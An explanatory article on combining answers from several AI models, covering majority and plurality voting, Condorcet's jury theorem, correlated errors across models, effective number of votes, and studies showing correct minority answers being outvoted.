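# How aggregating several AI answers can erase the correct minority view

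## Combining several AI answers into one

Answer aggregation is the practice of putting one question to several AI models, or to one model several times, and combining the replies into a single answer. The models or repeated samples form a *panel*, and the procedure that combines their replies is an *aggregation rule*. The most familiar rule is the *majority vote*, which reports the most frequent answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "natural first instinct" of earlier work on combining language models. Voting often improves accuracy, but when most of the panel is wrong and a few members (a *correct minority*) are right, it discards the right answer, and a user who sees only the result cannot tell that any member gave it. Whether a correct minority's answer is reported depends on the aggregation rule.

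A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its reply one fragment at a time and normally chooses each fragment with some randomness, so it may give three different answers when asked the same hard question five times. Models from different companies also differ in the text they learned from and the mistakes they make. People combine answers in the hope that wrong answers will differ and correct ones will match, so that agreement is a sign of correctness. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models agreed unanimously on 85% of the problems in MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time because the models shared misconceptions.

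### Where systems use panels

The simplest use of combined answers is question answering. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) asked one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 2,450 difficult medical questions. A single reply was right 39.88% of the time. Taking the most common of five independent replies raised accuracy to 41.06% and used about five times the computation.

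Commercial products do something similar, usually with a more complex method than a vote. The documentation for xAI's *Multi Agent* describes a beta service in which 4 or 16 copies of the company's Grok model discuss a user's query and a "leader agent" writes the answer. By default the user receives only the leader's output. The other agents' reasoning is returned only on request and in encrypted form, so the user learns of a disagreement only if the leader mentions it. Microsoft's Model Council, a mode of its Researcher tool, takes nearly the opposite approach and shows users where the models disagree. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a Microsoft employee writing as gauravanand (2026) explained that the mode runs an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model on the same question and has another model summarise where their reports agree and diverge. Both full reports remain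 available beside the summary, according to Microsoft's support page, which still lists the mode as an early-access feature.

Panels also grade other models' work. Human marking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a *judge model*, which reads an answer and scores it. Some judge models are harsh, and some favour text from their own model family. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, therefore has three judge models from three developers mark every essay and takes the median score, so that one unusually high or low mark has little effect. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes an earlier panel of smaller models from different families that tracked human judgements better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost. A grader can also consult one judge repeatedly. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used up to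 nine votes from the same model to decide whether a piece of work met a given criterion.

The remaining use is monitoring, which is part of *oversight* (people or other models checking an AI system's answers or actions for errors and misconduct). In *AURA-Eval* (2026), five judge models labelled records of the actions of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) for safety. When all five agreed, their label matched the reference label 97.7% of the time. On 140 of the 243 records, a majority agreed but the panel was not unanimous. On those records, the best single judge matched the reference 60.7% of the time and the worst 44.3%. The aggregation rule matters only when a panel splits, and in this test the panel split on the records that were hardest to judge.

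### The rules, on one example

Suppose a company asks five models how many days' notice it must give to end a supply contract. Three models rely on the main clause and answer 30. The other two also account for an amendment at the back of the contract and correctly answer 60.

A majority vote gives 30. (If the panel had split 2–1–1–1, the leading answer would have had less than half the votes, and the same procedure would be a *plurality vote*.) A weighted vote gives some members more influence than others, perhaps based on their past accuracy or on the certainty they express (*confidence weighting*). If each of the two dissenters counted double, 60 would win by four to three. In a discussion, or *deliberation*, the members read one another's answers and may revise their own before the vote. The amendment might persuade the three, or the two might adopt the majority's answer whether or not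 its reasons are good, which is *conformity*. Compromise produces an answer between the two, say 45 days, which no member gave and which is also wrong. A *consensus requirement*, under which the members must agree before the system reports anything, can lead a panel to compromise. A judge model can read all five answers with their reasons and pick one. If it picks 60, it has *overridden* the majority and corrected an error, which is a *rescue*. An override that replaces a right answer with a wrong one is a *regression*. A *dissent report* gives 30 as the main answer and adds that two of the five models answered 60, citing an amendment, so the company knows what to check.

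### Three histories behind one wrong answer

Suppose the company receives the answer 30 and later finds out that it should have been 60. It cannot tell from the answer alone what went wrong. Two models may have answered 60 in the final vote and been outvoted. Two models may have started with 60 but switched to 30 during the discussion, making the final vote five to nothing. Or every model may have missed the amendment from the start. In the first two cases, the aggregation procedure erased a right answer. In the third, no model gave the right answer and, as Ji and colleagues put it, no selection rule can recover it. The company would then need better models, or at least different ones, rather than a better way of counting votes.

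Researchers usually measure the loss by comparing the system's accuracy with its *at-least-one-correct accuracy*, the share of questions on which some panel member is right. No rule that only selects among the given answers can exceed this ceiling. If researchers compute the ceiling from the answers given after a discussion, they miss every right answer that a member abandoned along the way. Using the first answers instead includes those, but doesn't distinguish them from right answers that lost the vote.

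In the medical experiments of Ji and colleagues, the ceiling computed from first answers was 13 to 14 percentage points above the accuracy that the systems achieved. When a correct first answer was present but a wrong one was more common, a committee of five that exchanged answers before a final judge chose among them ended with the popular wrong answer in 73.25% of cases. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found a gap of up to 32.3 points in teams of ten copies of one small model that debated over three rounds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) interprets that gap as correct answers discarded by the vote, and cautions that the figure shows this failure can happen but not how common it is. The caution is sound, but the interpretation is too narrow, because Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the loss to members who gave up correct answers under the influence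 of their peers. Such gaps also overstate how much a better rule for combining answers could recover, because the ceiling includes lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a member that guesses blindly is right a quarter of the time, but no rule would have good grounds to choose its answer.

Often, none of the answers is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight answers to each question from three medical benchmarks. All eight initially agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, the harder benchmark that Ji and colleagues used, the answers were unanimous less often, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

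Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, sorted 100 failed debates by hand. In 65, the members had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In 17, a right answer came up during the debate but the final step missed it. In the other 18, either a member with the right answer conformed to the others, or the debate degenerated into repetition and muddled formatting. These counts give only a rough idea of how common the three histories are, because the categories do not match them exactly (a debate full of shared error may still contain a stray right answer) and the debaters were mostly small models. Still, the sample suggests that in most failures a better aggregation rule would have helped little.

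### How often a correct minority loses

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest count of correct answers that were outvoted. Its panel consisted of GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic. One model was instructed to be a rigorous auditor who resists conformity, another a balanced analyst, and the third an intuitive challenger. They answered each question independently, then went through two rounds in which each model read the others' replies and stated whether it had changed its mind. He and colleagues took the majority of the final answers.

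The panel ended split two to one on 686 of 1,754 questions (39.1%) from six benchmarks. The lone member was right in 175 of those splits, about one in four. The majority vote was right on 74.3% of all questions, and at least one final answer was right on 84.3%.

| Benchmark | Questions | Final 2–1 splits | Minority right | Vote accuracy | At-least-one-correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 253 | 115 | 54 (47.0%) | 54.9% | 76.3% |
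| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96 | 33 | 14 (42.4%) | 71.9% | 86.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 210 | 76 | 21 (27.6%) | 62.4% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 137 | 76 | 16 (21.1%) | 70.8% | 82.5% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 726 | 236 | 49 (20.8%) | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 332 | 150 | 21 (14.0%) | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| All six | 1,754 | 686 | 175 (25.5%) | 74.3% | 84.3% |

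These percentages imply that the vote was wrong on about 450 questions. A correct minority was outvoted on 175 of them. On the other 275 or so, no member held the right answer at the end, though some may have held it before the discussion. Outvoting therefore accounts for roughly two in five of this panel's errors, a much larger share than in the hand-sorted debates of Li and colleagues. That difference is unsurprising, since the models, questions and form of debate were also different. Within this experiment, the rate of outvoting ranged from 14.0% of splits on WinoGrande to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA, and some of the groups were small, with only 33 splits from ARC-Challenge. None of the three models was near the frontier by late 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger panels.

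The results do not support siding with the dissenter as a general policy. He and colleagues calculated that reversing every split would produce 175 rescues and 511 regressions, and lower accuracy by 19.16 percentage points. That may overstate the loss, because it treats the majority as right in all of the other 511 splits, and both sides can be wrong when a question has more than two possible answers. But the vote left only about 275 questions without any right final answer, so the majority must have been right in at least 236 of the splits, which is still more than the 175 rescues. CommonsenseQA is the only benchmark where the choice is close to even.

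*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that even an ideal panel will often include a lone dissenter, since every adviser is sometimes wrong. Suppose five models answer questions with two possible answers, and each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Exactly one model will be wrong on 41% of questions, while a lone correct model will face four wrong ones on fewer than 1%. When such a panel splits three to two, as in the contract example, the majority is right 80% of the time. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, so these odds are idealised, but they show why a dissenting vote by itself is weak evidence against the majority.

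A rule can gain some of the ten points between 74.3% and 84.3% only by using something other than the vote count to distinguish the 175 splits with a correct minority from the rest. He and colleagues built a classifier to do this, and it gained 1.71 of the ten points.

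## Majority voting and the questions it makes worse

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than a single juror, and a larger jury does better still. The theorem helps explain why a panel of AI models often beats one of its members. By the same arithmetic, when each member is more likely to be wrong than right on a question, a vote lowers the chance of a right answer, and adding members lowers it further.

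### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, n, each of whom is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of the voters are right, and the probability of that is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and each term of the sum is the probability that exactly k voters are right.

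The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern statement of the theorem, which has two assumptions. *Competence* means that every voter has the same probability p of being right, and that p is above one half. *Independence* means that one voter's being right does not change the probability that another is right. Under both assumptions, the probability P(n) that a majority of n voters is right rises with n and approaches 1. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority has a 75.3% chance of being right with 11 voters, 92.6% with 51 and 97.9% with 101.

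The formula treats right and wrong answers alike, so if each voter is right only 40% of the time, List and Goodin's figures for 60% become the probabilities that the majority is wrong. Suppose each model in the contract example has a 0.4 probability of noticing the amendment and so answering 60 days. One model is then right 40% of the time, a majority of five 31.7% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 15% of the time. On average, ten members of a panel of 25 still give the right answer, the same share as in a smaller panel, but they are outvoted more often because the split in a larger panel is usually closer to 60–40.

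### More than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes. List and Goodin proved a version of the theorem for plurality voting. They assume that each voter independently picks one of several options with fixed probabilities, and is more likely to pick the right option than any single wrong one. The right option is then more likely than any other to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Suppose each voter has a 35% chance of picking the right option, a 20% chance of picking one wrong option and a 15% chance of picking each of three others. The chance that the right option is the sole winner is 50.6% with 11 voters and 97.4% with 101.

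The result reverses when one wrong answer is even slightly more popular than the right one. List and Goodin also worked out a case in which each voter has a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of choosing each of three options. The leading option wins outright with probability 60.5% among 51 voters and 96.5% among 1,001. They assumed the leading option was correct, but the calculation doesn't depend on that. If the 40% option is a common misconception and the correct answer has 35%, a panel of 1,001 will report the misconception 96.5% of the time.

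Majority voting needs many samples when the two most likely answers have similar probabilities. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between those probabilities, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) shows that if the right answer has probability u and a less likely wrong answer has probability v, the chance that the wrong one gets at least as many of n votes is at most (1 − (√u − √v)²)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. Each extra vote lowers this bound by about 2.5% when the probabilities are 50% and 30%, but by only about 0.2% when they are 40% and 35%.

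### Easy and hard questions together

Benchmarks and deployed systems' daily work both mix questions that each model is more likely to get right with questions it is more likely to get wrong. In a set of two-answer questions, for example, each model might be right with probability 0.8 on 80% of the questions and 0.3 on the other 20%, with the models answering independently on any given question.

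| Voters | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 78.6% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 6.2% | 80.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

The last column shows that five voters beat one by almost nine points, but the whole gain comes from the easy questions. On the hard ones, the five-voter majority cuts accuracy nearly in half, although at least one of the five is right on 83.2% of them. A correct minority is therefore outvoted on two-thirds of the hard questions with five voters, and on 93% with 13.

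Overall accuracy peaks at 13 voters and then falls back towards 80%. The easy questions settle sooner because 0.8 is further from one half than 0.3 is. Once the panel gets nearly all of them right, extra votes can gain little there, but they keep removing right answers from the hard questions. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), Chen and colleagues (2024) showed that vote accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of calls to a language model grows, and attributed this to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

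Condorcet's formula, applied to the average accuracy of 70%, predicts 83.7% accuracy for five voters and near-certainty for a large panel. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and across the whole set of questions they are not. One model's mistake suggests that the question is hard, which makes another model's mistake more likely. Errors are independent on any single question, but the hard questions violate the formula's other assumption, competence, because each model is more likely to be wrong than right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realistic decisions almost never satisfy both assumptions at once.

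The encyclopedia gives a weaker theorem for this situation. Overall accuracy keeps rising with the size of the panel if, for every distance from one half, questions with p that far above it are at least as common as questions with p that far below it. The example breaks this condition because a fifth of its questions have p = 0.3 and none have p = 0.7, so accuracy can fall after 13 votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that, as the number of votes grows, accuracy on any mixture of questions approaches the share with p above one half, plus half the share with p exactly at one half. With unlimited votes, the majority is therefore always right on a question the model gets right 51% of the time, and always wrong on one it gets right 49% of the time.

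### A wrong favourite and an unlucky sample

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into two parts. They were studying models that train on their own majority answers, but the arithmetic applies to any vote over repeated samples. For a question with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the majority of n samples differs from the model's most likely answer. The probability that the vote is wrong is then exactly

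U = (1 − B)V + B(1 − V).

B depends only on the model and the question. V comes from the luck of sampling, and it shrinks at least exponentially as samples accumulate:

V ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

This bound puts V below 5% after about 40 samples when p is 0.3 or 0.7, and after about 600 when p is 0.45 or 0.55.

Taking more samples reduces V but doesn't change B. If B is 0, the error equals V, so more samples reduce it toward 0. If B is 1, the error equals 1 − V, because the vote is right only when the sample misrepresents the model, which happens less often with a larger sample. In the example above, a vote of five gets 4.6% of all questions wrong on easy questions (B = 0) and another 16.7% wrong on hard ones (B = 1). With a vote of 13, the share from easy questions falls to 0.6% and the share from hard questions rises to 18.8%.

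Wang and colleagues point out that the samples alone generally cannot reveal B. If 30 of 32 samples agree, their answer is almost certainly the model's most likely one, but the count does not show whether it is correct. Statistical rules for deciding when to stop sampling have the same limit. *CITE* (2026) provides one that certifies, at an error rate the user sets, that an answer is the model's most likely one, but does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

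### Self-consistency

The best-known form of majority voting with language models is *self-consistency*, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The system samples many such chains for one question and reports the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% with one chain and 74.4% with a vote over 40. Each chain is sampled separately from the same prompt, so the answers to a given question are independent, whereas answers from different models trained on similar text may not be. When self-consistency lowers accuracy on a question, the cause is therefore the model's lack of competence on that question.

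Accuracy does not always improve steadily with the number of samples, although the guide also claims that it does. It does so on any two-answer question where the model is more likely to give the right answer, and often on a benchmark's average. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that taking more samples does not guarantee improvement, even when the vote is weighted by perfectly accurate scores. At-least-one-correct accuracy, by contrast, never falls as samples accumulate. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a right answer with any positive probability will eventually appear among the samples, but it wins a large vote only if it is the single most likely answer.

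Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, measured both quantities on four mathematics contests of 30 problems each. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to generate 128 solutions to each problem, then held votes among groups of eight solutions.

| Contest | One answer | Vote of eight | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.2% | 81.6% | 85.6% |
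| AIME 2025 | 69.3% | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| HMMT 2024 | 41.6% | 44.6% | 61.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 46.0% | 56.4% | 65.5% |

Voting helped on all four contests, but by very different amounts. On AIME 2025 it added 9.4 points and fell 4.8 points short of the ceiling. On HMMT 2024, the hardest of the four for this model, it added 3 points and fell 17 short. With 30 problems in a contest, 3 points is about one problem, so the exact ranking of the contests means little. The gap on HMMT 2024 is equivalent to about five problems where a right answer lost the vote.

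### Which questions lose

Averages like these do not show how many individual questions a vote makes worse. Bahuguna counted them on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option questions from the GPQA science benchmark. He drew at least 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, and compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a vote over 64. The vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Bahuguna fixed his hypotheses using 47 of the questions, then tested them on the other 151, where the vote lowered accuracy on a similar share of questions.

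The average can rise while most questions get worse because the gains are larger than the losses. A large vote lowers accuracy only on questions where a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. The right answer to such a question must start below 50%, so accuracy can fall by less than 50 points. But with four options, the right answer can be the most popular at just over 25%, and a vote can then raise accuracy by almost 75 points. Bahuguna's results fit this pattern, with the worst losses at 47 and 46 points and the best gains at 66 and 70. His headline percentages count losses of any size, including a drop from 5% accuracy to zero, so they show how widespread the harm is but give little indication of its size. Llama's starting accuracy was also barely above the 25% expected from blind guessing.

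A system could avoid the damage if it knew which questions to vote on. Bahuguna tried taking eight samples, accepting the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise holding the full vote of 64. This saved computation, but accuracy was 36.8% and 31.2%, almost the same as voting on every question. Agreement was a poor guide because a model's samples often agreed on a wrong answer. On the questions where at least 75% of all samples gave the same answer, that answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

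Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of samples for each question, which gave accuracies of 48.6% and 44.0%. Part of that gain is luck, because he used the same samples to pick the number and to calculate the score. He estimates that the real room for improvement over a single answer is 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar room for improvement in small models that voted over five samples. In all 12 of their tests, voting only when it was best to do so gave between 109% and 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with less than a third of the computation. They also needed the answer key to decide when to vote, so these results are an upper limit that a working system may not reach.

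Wrong majorities are far more common than a model's average accuracy would suggest. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, analysed votes over 50 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, in four sets of runs. They calculated that if the model had its average accuracy on every question and its errors fell evenly on the wrong options, at most 0.6% of the votes would go to a wrong answer in three of the sets, and 8.8% in the fourth. The observed share was 42% to 60%. They then simulated votes in which each question had its own accuracy and its own popular wrong answers, both estimated from the model's other runs on that question. These simulations reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among samples when the majority was wrong. Most of that agreement thus reflects a stable preference for particular wrong answers, and drawing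 more samples would only confirm that preference. The simulations reproduced less of the agreement, 59% to 78%, on AIME, where the model must produce a number instead of picking an option.

Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which makes hard questions rarer but the remaining errors more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else about the model changed, and took eight samples per question on five benchmarks. Turning reasoning on reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%.

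However, the remaining wrong answers matched one another more often. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical rose from 65.0% to 77.1%. It rose in all ten such comparisons, though several were too noisy to be convincing alone. Matching errors matter in a plurality vote because a right answer with 35% of the votes can win when the wrong votes are spread across several options, but loses when they are concentrated on one. Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, taking eight samples instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned.

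All of these measurements come from models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. For stronger models, Bahuguna cites a test by a different Zhang and colleagues (2026), who asked GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings with the same meaning. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the wordings. Most of those errors were identical in every wording, so a vote across the wordings would have repeated them.

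## Shared errors and the number of independent votes

Repeated samples from one model mostly repeat the same mistakes. Combining different models helps only if they go wrong on different questions, or at least choose different wrong answers. Models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent (*correlated errors*). A second model therefore adds less information than it seems to, and a model with the right answer is more likely to face several votes for the same wrong answer.

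### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM had 71 models answering 14,042 four-option questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models answering 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two answers matched on questions both got wrong. They left out questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

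When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

Models from the same company matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, match about 13 points more often than two average models. The models a developer would choose first for a panel are therefore the ones whose wrong answers overlap most.

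This measure does not show how often two models fail on the same question in the first place. For that, researchers usually use the phi coefficient, φ. If two models are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share b, then

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂)).

The correlation between two models' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Two models that are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of questions if their errors were independent, and on 17% at φ = 0.391. On a question with two options, models that fail together must give the same wrong answer. With more options, they can give different wrong answers, so the result of a plurality vote depends both on how often they fail together and on how often they choose the same wrong answer when they do.

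### Why companies' models share errors

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text. *RAL2M* (2026) lists this overlap as a cause of dependence between models, and warns that several weak but similar models can outvote a strong one. In the contract example, three models might all answer 30 days because most contracts they learned from give 30 days' notice.

Models can also share an error because a wrong answer looks plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same one of the three wrong options 87% of the time. When the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", they tended to pick a concrete, plausible option instead.

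Some shared errors have causes other than misconceptions. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test, two depended on a document the models never received, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training data ended, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A faulty question or answer key makes every model look wrong at once.

Similar training methods may also cause models to share errors, but the evidence for this is weaker. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judge models, which decide which of two chatbot replies is better. When they trained three small open models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence against that kind of training being the sole cause, though lightly training small models may not reproduce the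 effects of a leading company's full training.

In the same experiments, errors were much more strongly correlated among leading models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Strong models may have eliminated their easy mistakes, so that they now fail only on questions that are hard for all of them. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and the correlation hardly changed, but they measured difficulty by the small models' errors, which may be a poor guide to which questions are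 hard for strong models.

Adding a different kind of model may not add an independent vote. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the verdicts where one such model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Part of this agreement may reflect unstated conventions among the human raters who supplied the "right" verdicts, which neither kind of model could know.

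### The effective number of votes

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a correlated panel. To derive it, score each member 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that every member's score has variance σ² and that every pair of scores has correlation φ. The variance of the average of k scores is then

(σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ),

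because each member's score varies together with those of the k − 1 others. The average of m independent scores has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

A panel of k members is worth k votes if φ is 0 and one vote if φ is 1. Nine members with φ = 0.391 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding members helps less and less, since m approaches 1/φ as the panel grows. With this correlation, five members are worth 1.95 votes, a hundred are worth 2.52, and no panel can exceed 2.56.

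Other tasks give even lower numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors of different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 models are worth 1.65 votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, so the three are worth about 1.2 votes. According to the same paper, the correlation between human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, which would make three people worth 1.9 to 2.5 votes. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction.

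The effective number of votes describes how precise an average is and does not predict how accurate a vote will be. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok had an effective number of 1.41 votes, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of 11 that mixed six leading models with five small open ones had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right only 91.5% of the time. The small models' votes were more independent but much less reliable. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel's majority was right more often than the trio's, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

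The formula also uses only pairs of models, which cannot show how often the whole panel fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate from the correlations between pairs put this share at about 2%.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu proved a limit that holds for every aggregation rule, however clever. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), they assume that a model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold, and that part of the score is common to all the models. If each model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited panel cannot fall below

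Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average correlation they measured among 12 models on medical questions was 0.55. With that figure and an accuracy of 80%, one model is wrong 20% of the time and an unlimited panel is still wrong at least 12.8% of the time.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effect of shared errors on an actual panel. The nine judge models came from seven families, with two each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets on language inference. In MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled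 each question, and their most common label counted as the right answer. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

To find out how well independent judges would have done, Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for questions on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated each judge's votes independently, using those rates.

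| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 7.6 points |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 6.8 points |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Dropping a judge raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI in six of nine cases. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised it by 1.3 points. Having the judges write out their reasoning first made their errors more alike and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The vote-weighting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the shortfall on any dataset.

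On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one question. The vote was wrong on 280 questions, so on 229 of them at least one judge had the right label. The judges all gave the same label on 319 questions. That label was right on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on 29, whereas a unanimous label from nine independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

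Choosing judges from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 independent votes.

Kohli attributes just 7% of the MNLI shortfall to shared difficulty, which is probably too low. The calculation measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, but a question that people find easy may still be hard for every model. The judges also chose "contradiction" much too often, so some of their errors may reflect a different understanding of the label. Neither objection makes the panel's vote more reliable, because shared errors weaken it just as much when they come from difficulty as when they have another cause. The comparison with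 human panels, which Kohli puts at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for ten people, is less reliable. It draws the human votes at random from the hundred people's answers, which guarantees that they are independent on any given question.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The Colombian law benchmark shows a similar loss on a larger panel. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the 305 questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, and at least one model had the right answer on about 43 of those.

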